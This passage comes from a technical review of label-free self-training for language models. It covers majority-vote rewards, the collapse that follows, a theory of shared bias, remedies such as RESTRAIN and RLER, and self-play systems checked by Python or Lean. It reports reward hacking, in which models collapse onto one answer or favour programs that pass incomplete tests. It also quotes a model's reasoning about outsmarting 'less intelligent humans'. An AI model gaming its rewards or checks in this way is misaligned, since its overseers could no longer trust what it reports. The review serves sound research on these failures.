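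This explanation fits less well for training on samples drawn at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of those samples contained no code, yet training on them still raised accuracy to 48.1% at the best setting. The gain evidently doesn't come mainly from correct training examples. But the paper's theory implies that, without truncation, a perfectly trained model would match the original model at a different temperature, so some of the gain remains unexplained.

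Despite these gains, some scores on other tasks fell. Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts, while the 30-billion-parameter models' scores changed by about two points or less on such tests.

### How far the findings conflict

Sampling accounts for part of the difference. Training a model to imitate its own text, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, only reproduces the model, whereas simple self-distillation is designed to change its distribution. Nakamura and colleagues don't report their sampling temperature, so it is unclear how close their loop came to pure imitation.

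The number of rounds also matters, even for a sampling rule that helps once. Suppose ten next tokens are equally good and equally likely. An 80% truncation rule keeps eight of them. If the model learns this perfectly and the procedure repeats, the number falls to seven, six, five and then four. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran only one round, so their results don't show whether the gain would last over more rounds.

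In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran five rounds of self-training on smaller programming models, using 5,000 unfiltered samples in each round. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 45.1% to 4.9% and Code Llama-7B from 32.8% to 17.7%. The two studies also differ in their models and training settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of repetition.

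One measure of success can also improve while another gets worse. If a model's probabilities match real text, any change to them raises its expected loss on that text, even if the change makes the programs the model writes more reliable. This can't explain the OLMo-2 results, because task scores fell there too.

Results conflict on whether the first round of training on a model's own unprompted text helps or hurts. OLMo-2-7B lost 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on HellaSwag, while the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B gained about 2.5 and 1.5. OLMo-2 trained once on a billion tokens at a peak learning rate of 0.00006, whereas Pythia trained 40 times on 5 million tokens at 0.00001. The models also had different pretraining, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

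The Pythia and Qwen gains count against a strict reading of Nakamura's conclusion, since they needed no crafted prompts, correct answers or quality filter. Simple self-distillation is a weaker counterexample, because people had collected the problems and chosen the sampling settings for each model. The gains came from one round of generated text, and some faded during training. None of these studies shows a model improving over repeated rounds of training on only its own unfiltered text.

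## When collapse comes and what delays it

Rewards such as majority vote can improve a model for hundreds of steps, but in many of the runs described so far, performance then declined. When the decline starts depends partly on how many problems the model trains on.

### The number of training problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Each run took 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems, but every larger subset led to reward hacking. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, no run with 32 problems collapsed and every run with 512 did.

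Repetition alone doesn't cause collapse, since the model that repeated its problems most often was among the stable ones. The researchers suggest that a small set causes only local overfitting, in which the model settles on answers to those few problems and otherwise changes little. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the training problems, was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

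These figures are presumably averages per token. A model that goes from giving an answer 40% of the time to always giving it must diverge from its starting point by at least log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, over the whole response. The measurement fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because collapse itself increases the divergence, and measuring on the training problems doesn't show how much the model changed on others.

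The earlier experiment by He and colleagues, which trained on 32 problems whose majority answer was wrong, also tests whether a small set is still safe when its pseudo-labels are bad. Training used only eight rollouts per problem, so in a few early steps one or two votes picked the correct answer by chance, but no later votes did. The model gained accuracy on other problems and did not collapse, so wrong pseudo-labels were not enough to cause collapse in a run of this size.

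Test-time training tends to look stable, perhaps because benchmarks are often small. Training the same model on the 40 AMC problems improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 without a later collapse. In a run on all of DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell.

They also looked for settings that would prevent the decline on large sets. For five intrinsic rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings combined, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over DAPO.

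Using more rollouts per problem is not a reliable fix either. When Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SRT, its best accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.2% with 16 rollouts, 79.2% with 64 and 76.2% with 128. More rollouts slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. But in He and colleagues' comparison of seven starting models, training collapsed sooner with 32 rollouts than with fewer.

### How a shared bias can grow

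The single-problem theorem can't explain why the number of problems matters, because it treats each problem separately. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding uses the contrast between shared and problem-specific parameters, described earlier, to derive a formula for when collapse begins.

Suppose that each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and that the model gives + with probability p. Let z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the model is undecided and moves further from zero as the model becomes more confident. The model samples three answers per problem, and the majority answer earns the reward.

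In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, three + answers raise z in proportion to 1 − p, and three − answers lower it in proportion to p. The effects of two-to-one votes cancel on average. The average change in z is therefore proportional to

F(z) = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training on one problem alone shifts probability towards the answer that is already more likely. With three samples, GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by √2.

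Ding then connects N problems by writing zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. Here uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, v is common to all problems, and λ is the strength of the coupling. The average change over time is

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows as 1/N. The second term comes from the shared v and does not shrink as the number of problems grows.

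If the model favours + on half the problems and − on the other half with equal confidence, ⟨F⟩ is zero and v doesn't change. Whether v stays there depends on how training responds to a small shift on all the problems at once. Take two problems with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, for which F is +0.048 and −0.048. If chance raises both probabilities by 0.02, F becomes +0.057 and −0.039. The sum is now positive, so training adds to the shift. With p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, raising both by 0.01 gives +0.067 and −0.076. That sum is negative, so training counteracts the shift.

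The boundary is where F stops increasing with z, at |z| = ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32. Problems with p between about 0.21 and 0.79 are in the unstable range.

Two processes therefore compete. Each problem's own sharpening eventually takes it out of the unstable range, but this takes time proportional to N. The shared bias grows in the meantime, at a rate that doesn't depend on N. If every problem starts with confidence |z| = a, the bias has grown by a factor of e^Λ when the problems leave the range, where

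Λ = λ²N ln[F*/F(a)]

and F* = 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, is the value of F at the boundary. In Ding's simulations, runs tended to collapse once Λ exceeded about 2.6. The critical number of problems is then

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Suppose λ is 0.2. At an initial confidence of 0.5, or a probability of about 0.62 for the favoured answer, F(a) is 0.0576, the logarithm is 0.514, and the critical size is about 126 problems. At a confidence of 1.0, or a probability of about 0.73, F(a) is 0.0909, the logarithm is 0.0574, and the critical size is about 1,130. Above a confidence of 1.32, the theory predicts that a small shared bias shrinks however many problems there are.

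The first figure is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but only because of the value chosen for λ. Ding did not measure the coupling in any pretrained language model, so the theory offers a reason for a threshold but does not predict its value. The theory does fit two other features of He and colleagues' experiments. In 600 steps, a model has time to settle its answers to 32 problems but not to 16,384. The formula also does not depend on whether the favoured answers are correct, which is consistent with the stable run on wrong majorities.

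The simulations followed the formula over a wide range. As the coupling and the initial confidence varied, the critical size went from 60 to 8,740 problems, while the critical value of Λ stayed between 2.1 and 3.6. Increasing the batch size 16-fold only about doubled the critical size. With Adam, the kind of optimiser developers normally use for language models, the critical size was about nine times as large as with the simple optimiser in the main simulations. In a variant where sharpening one problem also sharpened the others, a strong enough link prevented collapse at every size tested.

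### Testing the theory on a small Transformer

Ding next tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training on correct answers, each network trained on its own majority votes. Ding did 924 such runs, with between 16 and 2,048 problems.

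In the ordinary network, collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. For one starting model, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. In a typical collapse, the network gave the same answer to every problem, so its accuracy on new problems fell from 82% to 50%, which is chance.

Ding tested the cause more directly with a second version of the network, whose output had to reverse whenever the two groups of digits swapped places. This prevented any parameter from pushing all answers in one direction. None of its 168 runs collapsed, but when Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs did. This is good evidence that collapse on this task requires some way to push the answers to all the problems in the same direction.

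The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before self-training and used them in a simulation. On average, the simulation gave a 46% chance of collapse, but 71% of the runs collapsed. Ding also used the simulation to predict whether most runs would collapse for each condition and training-set size. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation did rank the runs well by risk of collapse.

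One ordinary network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The rule that confident models are safe therefore failed even in a small Transformer. Some of the theory's errors arose because training changed the couplings, though the couplings changed little in the ordinary networks.

### Remedies that need no labels

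Several methods try to make the reward more robust without using correct answers. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) spreads the reward over several answers and penalises rollouts when there is little agreement. M-GRPO (Bai and colleagues) includes a slowly updated copy of the model in the vote. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLER, which pools the votes of several models. It also tests Co-rewarding (introduced earlier as Co-Reward), which compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version.

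The table gives accuracy in per cent. The M-GRPO row covers only MATH-500 and uses the last checkpoint of each training run. The other rows are averages over six benchmarks, with a different set for RESTRAIN than for the last two methods.

| Method | Starting model | Before training | Majority vote | With the remedy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
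| M-GRPO with entropy filter | Qwen3-4B-Base | 61.5 | 47.5 | 79.8 | not reported |
| Co-rewarding | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| RLER | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

### Softer votes and penalties

RESTRAIN treats every answer the model gives as a possible pseudo-label. It computes a GRPO update for each one and combines the updates, giving larger weights to more common answers. In the running example, with four A, three B and one each of C, D and E, majority vote gives each B rollout an advantage of −0.82. If the weights were proportional to the votes, the combined advantages would be about +0.19 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.29 for each of the others. If B were the correct answer, the update would then reinforce it slightly.

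The method adds two safeguards. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, it treats all the rollouts as wrong and makes them less likely. It also gives problems with low agreement a smaller weight in training, computed once from the starting model. When Yu, Su and colleagues recomputed the weights during training, the run collapsed at around 100 steps, presumably because the model's growing confidence raised the weights of problems it got wrong.

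The full RESTRAIN method, trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, came within 0.4 points of training with correct answers on average across six benchmarks. The gap is this small largely because of one science benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9%, against 73.7% with correct answers. On the other five, it averaged 44.9%, compared with 46.9% for training with correct answers and 38.7% for training with majority vote. With an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% over all six, against 39.6% with correct answers.

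Plain majority vote collapsed after about 50 steps in this set-up, while RESTRAIN was still improving after more than 1,500. But RESTRAIN's success depended on a narrow range of settings. The parameter σ controls how evenly the weights are spread over the answers. The average score was 51.0% with σ at 0.5, but it fell to 42.2% at 0.25 and to 37.0% at 1, below the starting model's score. Doubling the penalty for low agreement reduced the average score to 39.1%. RESTRAIN also beat majority vote when trained on a second set of 5,000 synthetic problems, but Yu, Su and colleagues did not vary the number of problems systematically or test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

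SIF, the refinement of self-certainty described earlier, also avoids relying on a single summary of confidence. Lu and colleagues designed it after ranking the tokens in each response by certainty and rewarding only one part of the ranking at a time. Rewarding certainty in the top tenth led to rapid gains and then a large decline, while rewarding it in the bottom tenth preserved more of the early improvement. On two models, SIF's last checkpoints averaged 0.7 and 1.3 points below the best ones, and on the third they averaged 0.1 above. A test-time version kept its gains for 80 steps, which is too few to conclude much about late collapse.

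### A slow-moving teacher

M-GRPO keeps a second copy of the model, whose parameters follow those of the model in training:

θ_copy ← mθ_copy + (1 − m)θ_model.

With m at 0.99, an example value from Bai and colleagues, each of the copy's parameters is an average in which its value 69 steps earlier has half the weight. The copy supplies eight of the 32 rollouts for each vote, so it can partly counter a sudden change in the current model. However, eight votes can't overturn a unanimous 24, and the copy gradually adopts any change that lasts.

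The method also discards rollouts with unusually low entropy before the vote. If the middle half of the rollouts for a problem have entropies between 0.4 and 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25. The cutoff depends on the other rollouts, so it adapts as entropy changes during training.

M-GRPO's main benefit is that the model keeps its gains. Its last checkpoint scored 79.8% on MATH-500, slightly above SRT's best checkpoint and far above SRT's last. The filter contributed little to this, since M-GRPO apparently reached 79.7% without it, though the paper's table labels that row as SRT. Bai and colleagues show stable training for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on MATH. They compare M-GRPO only with SRT, and do not report the number of training steps or test other values of m. The results therefore show that M-GRPO stayed stable longer than SRT in the same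 experiment, but not how long it stays stable.

### Rephrased questions and several models

Co-rewarding can help only where rephrasing a question changes the most common answer. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, it gained 2.3 points over majority vote on maths benchmarks. In another test, where the model was trained on general questions and evaluated on a broad knowledge benchmark, the gain was 0.8 points. These scores measure accuracy and don't show how long Co-rewarding delays collapse.

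RLER is based on an analysis of which reward errors do the most harm. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems with majority-vote rewards and used the known answers to correct some of those rewards. Final accuracy was 57.6% without corrections and 74.8% when they rewarded every correct rollout. Removing 30% of the rewards for wrong rollouts raised accuracy slightly more, to 75.4%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%.

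Part of this difference exists because when the vote is wrong, the winning wrong answer has at least as many rollouts as the correct one, so there are more false rewards to remove than missed rewards to restore. But rewarding wrong answers also did more harm than failing to reward correct ones in a separate test that kept the total amount of error constant.

RLER normally trains two copies of the same model, each on half of the problems. Each copy writes eight rollouts per problem, and all 16 count in the vote. The reward then mixes majority vote with the share of rollouts that gave the same answer:

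r = α × (1 if the answer won the vote, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the answer's share),

where α measures how confident the two copies are in the winning answer. If α is 0.4 in the running example, A earns 0.64, B earns 0.18 and each of the others earns 0.06. The method also trains on fewer of the winning rollouts when confidence is low. At the end, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

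RLER beat Co-rewarding on DAPO by 2.2 points and came within 1.4 points of training with correct answers. It also lost less variety than majority vote. Pass@8 fell from 54.8% to 52.8% with RLER and to 47.1% with majority vote. The gap to training with correct answers was much wider on the arithmetic problems, which the researchers generated so that no model could have memorised them. On these problems, a version with four copies went from 41.5% before training to 71.5% after, while training with correct answers reached 93.2%.

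The copies start out identical, so their vote can help only once training has made them different. Tan and colleagues measured how much more accurate the vote was than the average copy. The advantage grew from 0.5 points at the start to 4.9 points at 40% of the run, then fell to 2.1 points by the end. A longer run would show whether it keeps shrinking. They tested RLER on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The copies always came from one starting model, so the results don't show whether models from different developers would correct each other better.

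### Entropy bonuses

A bonus for next-token entropy can make a model write incoherent text. Ding tested a different bonus, which rewards variety in the answers across a batch of problems. If p̄ is the average probability of + in the batch, the bonus is β times the entropy of p̄. It is largest when half the answers are + and half are −, which is possible even if the model is certain about each problem. In the simplified theory, any β above one half stops a uniform bias from growing.

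Without the bonus, seven of eight runs of the small Transformer collapsed onto one answer, while none of 24 did with β at 0.5 or more. But even with the bonus, accuracy on new problems stayed near chance. Once the bonus had blocked the bias towards a single answer, another shared direction took over, and the network confidently applied an arbitrary rule that gave balanced answers. The bonus also suits only problems whose correct answers vary, and Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model.

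### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable once confidence and correctness no longer match. Their tuning results support this for plain intrinsic rewards on large sets of difficult problems, though the 1,000-step run used only one small base model. Training with plain majority vote does not always cause collapse within one long pass over the data. In the arithmetic experiment by Tan et al., which made one pass over 375,000 problems, accuracy ended about 16 points above where it started, though well below the level reached by training with correct answers.

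In theory, a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward under majority vote, RESTRAIN, M-GRPO, Co-rewarding and RLER. Unanimous rollouts have zero advantage, so none of these rewards brings a collapsed model back. The methods can only make collapse less likely. But a model that reliably solves every problem earns the same reward, so the existence of the collapsed state doesn't prove that training must end there.

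The strongest evidence that collapse is not inevitable comes from a test in which RLER improved smoothly as Tan and colleagues increased the unlabelled data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples. Their description of the test does not name the dataset, and 1,024,000 is more than the number of problems in either DAPO (about 17,000) or the arithmetic set. If the samples are problems, including repeats, the longest run was about 15 times as long as the one in which He and colleagues saw collapse after four passes over DAPO. If they are rollouts, with 16 per problem, the longest run covered 64,000 problems, slightly fewer than those four passes.

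A long stable run can still end in collapse. When Yu, Su and colleagues removed the fixed problem weights from RESTRAIN, the model improved faster at first and remained stable for about 1,500 steps, far longer than with majority vote. Its accuracy then dropped sharply.

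## Self-written problems and checks from outside the model

The loops described so far take their problems from an existing collection. A model can also write its own problems, which removes the limit on their number but adds a source of error, because a self-written question may have no correct answer or more than one. Some of these loops still score each answer by its agreement with the model's other answers, while others use a program to score it.

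### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three stages:

1. The Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty if many questions in the batch have similar wording.
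2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. A question stays only if between three and seven answers match the most common one.
3. The Solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps with the majority-vote reward.

In the running example, four of ten rollouts give A, so p is 0.4 and the question would earn 0.8. It would earn the same if the correct answer were B, or if the question were too vague to have an answer. The reward favors questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, and difficulty is only one possible reason for the inconsistency.

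After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9%, and its average on three general benchmarks rose from 26.3% to 31.2%. The gains are 7.4 and 4.8 points in the paper's tables, but 6.5 and 7.5 in its abstract. With an untrained Challenger, the maths average reached 45.0%, so training the Challenger accounts for about two thirds of the maths gain, but only a third for Qwen3-8B-Base.

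The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model over four rounds, from a separate test that also used a single model in both roles. Google's Gemini supplied the reference answers for the pseudo-labels. All figures are percentages.

| Round | Maths average, two models | Correct pseudo-labels | Maths average, one model | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
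| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

The labels became less accurate partly because the questions became harder. The Solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of those from round 3. But wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the larger model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety or a growing bias also contributes.

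### Self-Questioning Language Models

In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and answers questions, starting from a single prompt that names a topic. The model answers each question four times, and each answer is rewarded if it matches the majority. The question gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if all four agree or all four differ. The model trains on answering at every step but on writing questions only at every fifth step.

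For programming, the model writes five tests along with each question, and the reward for an answer is the fraction of those tests it passes. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, except in the last column, which is for the model's programming version.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
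| Reward for correct format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | not applicable |
| Full method | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |
| Full method, question writing untrained | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |

Formatting explains little of the gain on multiplication but could explain 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations. Training the model to write better questions added one to five points.

The arithmetic questions grew harder within 20 steps, from 563 + 247 − 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. In the sample solution to the second question, the model rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, although the correct value is about 235.7. If most rollouts took the same shortcut, the loop would reinforce it. The results give each run's best test accuracy within 100 steps, so they don't show how accuracy develops over a longer run.

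### On-Policy Self-Training

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, also start from topics, but they use the self-written answer as a hint and not as a target:

1. A generator receives a topic such as "Abstract Algebra" and writes a question, some reasoning and an answer.
2. It answers the question again without seeing its first attempt, and then answers a paraphrase. The question stays only if all three answers agree.
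3. The student, which is the copy in training, answers several times. If every answer matches the generator's, the question is too easy and drops out.
4. The student writes a response from the question alone. A teacher, which also sees the generator's reasoning and answer, gives its own probabilities for each next token of that response, and the student trains to match them.
5. After each update, the teacher's parameters move 5% of the way towards the student's. The next round uses new questions.

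The researchers trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, separately on the topics of each benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, the starting model already scored 69.9% and gained only 1.2 points. Much of the 10.2-point gain without reasoning therefore probably comes from knowledge the model could already reach by reasoning.

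With reasoning, the average over four benchmarks rose from 58.4% to 63.0%. The same kind of training with human-written questions and solutions reached 62.8%, and the researchers' own version of R-Zero reached 61.6%.

Using the answer as a hint also limits the harm from errors. With both filters off, making three quarters of the answers wrong lowered MMLU accuracy from 42.7% to 40.8%. With direct fine-tuning on the same answers, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below that of the starting model.

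MMLU accuracy was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both 12 and 20. The loop stopped improving but did not collapse. But the 20 rounds used only 5,700 questions in total (285 per round), fewer than R-Zero's Challenger writes in one round. The slow teacher mattered, since accuracy reached only 38.1% when the teacher copied the student after every update.

### Code execution and formal proofs

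An error that the model makes consistently can pass every filter in these loops, except where a program tests the answer. An outside check applies such a test to every answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use Python. Their model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The system rejects programs that fail, use forbidden packages or give different outputs in two runs. The model then has to solve one of three tasks:

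- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that produces a given output;
- write a program from a description and some input–output pairs, which must also work on hidden pairs.

If s is the share of correct solutions, the reward for the task is 1 − s, or zero when s is 0 or 1. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts has a reward of 0.875. If the other seven attempts agreed on a wrong output, majority vote would select it, but here Python has already determined the correct answer, so the one correct attempt gets the reward.

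Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average over programming and maths from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated maths problems, scored 48.6%. Qwen's maths score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although every training task was about programs. Llama-3.1-8B gained only about three points. On tasks like those in training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off.

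*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing set of maths problems and combines a vote with Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs. The most common answer becomes the candidate, and the system tries to prove in Lean that it is correct. If the proof succeeds, every rollout with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only one candidate per problem saves computation.

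If no proof succeeds, JURY-RL penalises the candidate and redistributes the reward among the other answers. Let α be the candidate's share of the rollouts and c the strength of the penalty. For a rollout with another answer, let z be the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with it, and z̄ the average of z. The rewards are

- −cα + cα² for the candidate;
- α(z − z̄) + cα² for each other rollout.

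In the running example, with c set to 1, each A rollout gets −0.24, each B rollout gets 0.24, and C, D and E get 0.08 each. This update helps if B is correct, but it penalizes the right answer if A is correct and the system failed to find a proof.

In tests with three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, JURY-RL outperformed the other label-free methods in maths. Its pass@1 was comparable to that of training on correct answers, and its pass@k was higher.

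### Rewards from unlabelled text

Ordinary text can also provide an outside check, because it already contains the correct next words. He et al. describe several methods that use this. RPT rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly after some reasoning. RLP rewards reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, for instance, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69.

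Rewards based on existing text have far more material to draw on than rewards that need problems with known answers, and the model can't change the text. But they measure agreement with what someone wrote, which may be false, and a passage usually has many reasonable continuations besides the one in the text.

### Why a fixed check helps, and where it fails

The main argument for outside checks is that they do not weaken as the model changes. R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate during training, whereas Python gives the same output for the same deterministic program at any stage of training. A model that always answers 1 earns the full reward under majority voting, but in the output-prediction task it earns a reward only when the program outputs 1.

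The argument holds for any given question and answer, but it does not guarantee that the reward stays accurate overall, because training changes which answers the model gives. Suppose a model never writes a correct program for some problem, but 1% of its programs pass an incomplete set of tests. Only those programs get full marks, so training makes them more common. The tests haven't changed, but a larger share of the model's wrong programs now passes them.

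In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the model writes its own tests, including the expected outputs, so a correct program can fail because the model made a mistake in the test. Python runs the code, but the expected outputs still come from the model. *Absolute Zero* avoids this by running a program to get the expected outputs.

A formal proof supports an answer only if the problem was translated faithfully. In the earlier problem, eight positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. If the Lean translation omitted "positive", zero would also count, and Lean could certify nine as the answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues require faithful translation for their method, and expect translation errors mainly to leave candidates without a proof.

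Many tasks have no checker. Huang, Yu and colleagues note that creative writing and dialogue lack clear criteria for correctness. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of Challenger and Solver. Where checkers do exist, they miss whatever they don't test. In *Absolute Zero*, the Llama model once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Such reasoning does not affect the reward, because Python checks only the final answer.

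### A model that grades its own arithmetic

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. A solution takes some search to find but only one calculation to check. He et al. prompted a model to grade its own Countdown solutions and used the grades as the reward. They report sustained improvement, without the rise and fall in performance seen in their other self-training runs, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

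They class this reward as external because it relies on checking being easier than solving, not on the model's internal state. But they define intrinsic rewards as those "generated solely by the model itself", and a verdict that the model writes also fits that definition.

3 × 7 + 5 equals 26 regardless of how the model grades it, so a model that graded without mistakes would give the same rewards as a calculator. But the same parameters produce both the solutions and the verdicts, and training changes those parameters. If the model began to approve wrong solutions, it would earn rewards for them, and the loop would have no way to correct this.

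The reward is therefore better classed as intrinsic. If so, the experiment is evidence that an intrinsic reward can last when the model is good at checking, not that outside checks prevent collapse. Comparing the run with one in which a short program grades the solutions would show how much an outside check adds.

### Closed loops against correct answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, use the same kind of self-grading, which they call a closed loop. Most of their tests use Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who lies. If Ann says "Bob and I both lie", then Ann is lying and Bob tells the truth. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a program can check the answers.

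For each puzzle, the model writes eight solutions and judges each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counts as correct if at least 60% of the verdicts approve it, and as wrong if at least 60% reject it. The researchers then train the model to prefer the solutions it judged correct to those it judged wrong. In a second method, the model criticises and revises its solutions, then trains on pairs where it judges that the revision fixed a wrong solution. The reference runs sort the solutions using the true answers instead.

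The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best threshold for self-grading.

| Training, one round | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 | 17.3 |
| Self-grading | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 | 19.4 |
| Self-grading with revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 | 19.4 |
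| Correct answers | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 30.6 |

Only the 12-billion-parameter model came close to the results of training with correct answers. The run trained with correct answers did not use revision, so combining the two might do better still.

The 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds, improving less each time. Training first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five gave 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when both stages used correct answers.

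Qi and colleagues report a gap of about 8 to 13 points for this model, but the larger figure compares one self-graded stage with two stages that used correct answers. With equal numbers of stages, the gap is 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 after two. Self-grading also fell short on the easier puzzles. In the two-stage runs, it achieved about 64% of the gain from correct answers on puzzles with two to five people and 58% on those with six to eight.

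The order of the stages also mattered. Training with self-grading first and correct answers second reached 53.3%, the same as two stages with correct answers, while the reverse order reached at most 48.0%.

Much of the gap appears to come from poor grading. The 4-billion-parameter model graded 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. It was right 55% of the time and rejected 24 of the correct ones. After one round of training, it was right 72% of the time but still rejected 19 correct solutions. Poor grading also makes revision risky. In 100 cases, one revision fixed 27 wrong solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. For the smallest model, the two numbers were nearly equal.

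The gains fit the earlier account of sharpening, because pass@1 on the puzzles rose over the three self-graded rounds while pass@32 stayed at about 78%.

The researchers also trained on 20,000 general reasoning prompts. Gemma 3 4B improved slightly on MATH-500, from 75.8% to 77.4%, and did not improve on GSM8K. Not all of these prompts had known correct answers, so the test can't measure the gap between self-training and training on correct answers. The study also tested the released *Absolute Zero* models, one of which scored 32.8% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 49.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is not a fair test of the method, because the *Absolute Zero* model started from a base model without instruction tuning.

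### What "zero data" leaves in place

*R-Zero* and *Absolute Zero* use "zero data" to mean that nobody collected problems or answers for the training loop. People still chose much of what the models practised. For comparison, the table also includes the systems that don't claim to use zero data.

| System | Source of the problems | Source of the reward or training signal | What people still supplied |
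|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The model | Majority vote | A prompt with fields of maths and a target difficulty; a filter for questions |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | The model | Majority vote or self-written tests | A prompt for each task, revised by hand |
| On-Policy Self-Training | The model | A teacher with a self-written hint | Topics and question formats |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Three types of task, rules for valid programs and one example program |
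| JURY-RL | An existing dataset | Lean | The problems and software for translation and proof |
| Countdown experiment | A number game | The model's own verdict | The rules and a grading prompt |
| Closed-loop study | Puzzles and an existing dataset | The model's own verdict | The problems, their order of difficulty and the prompts |

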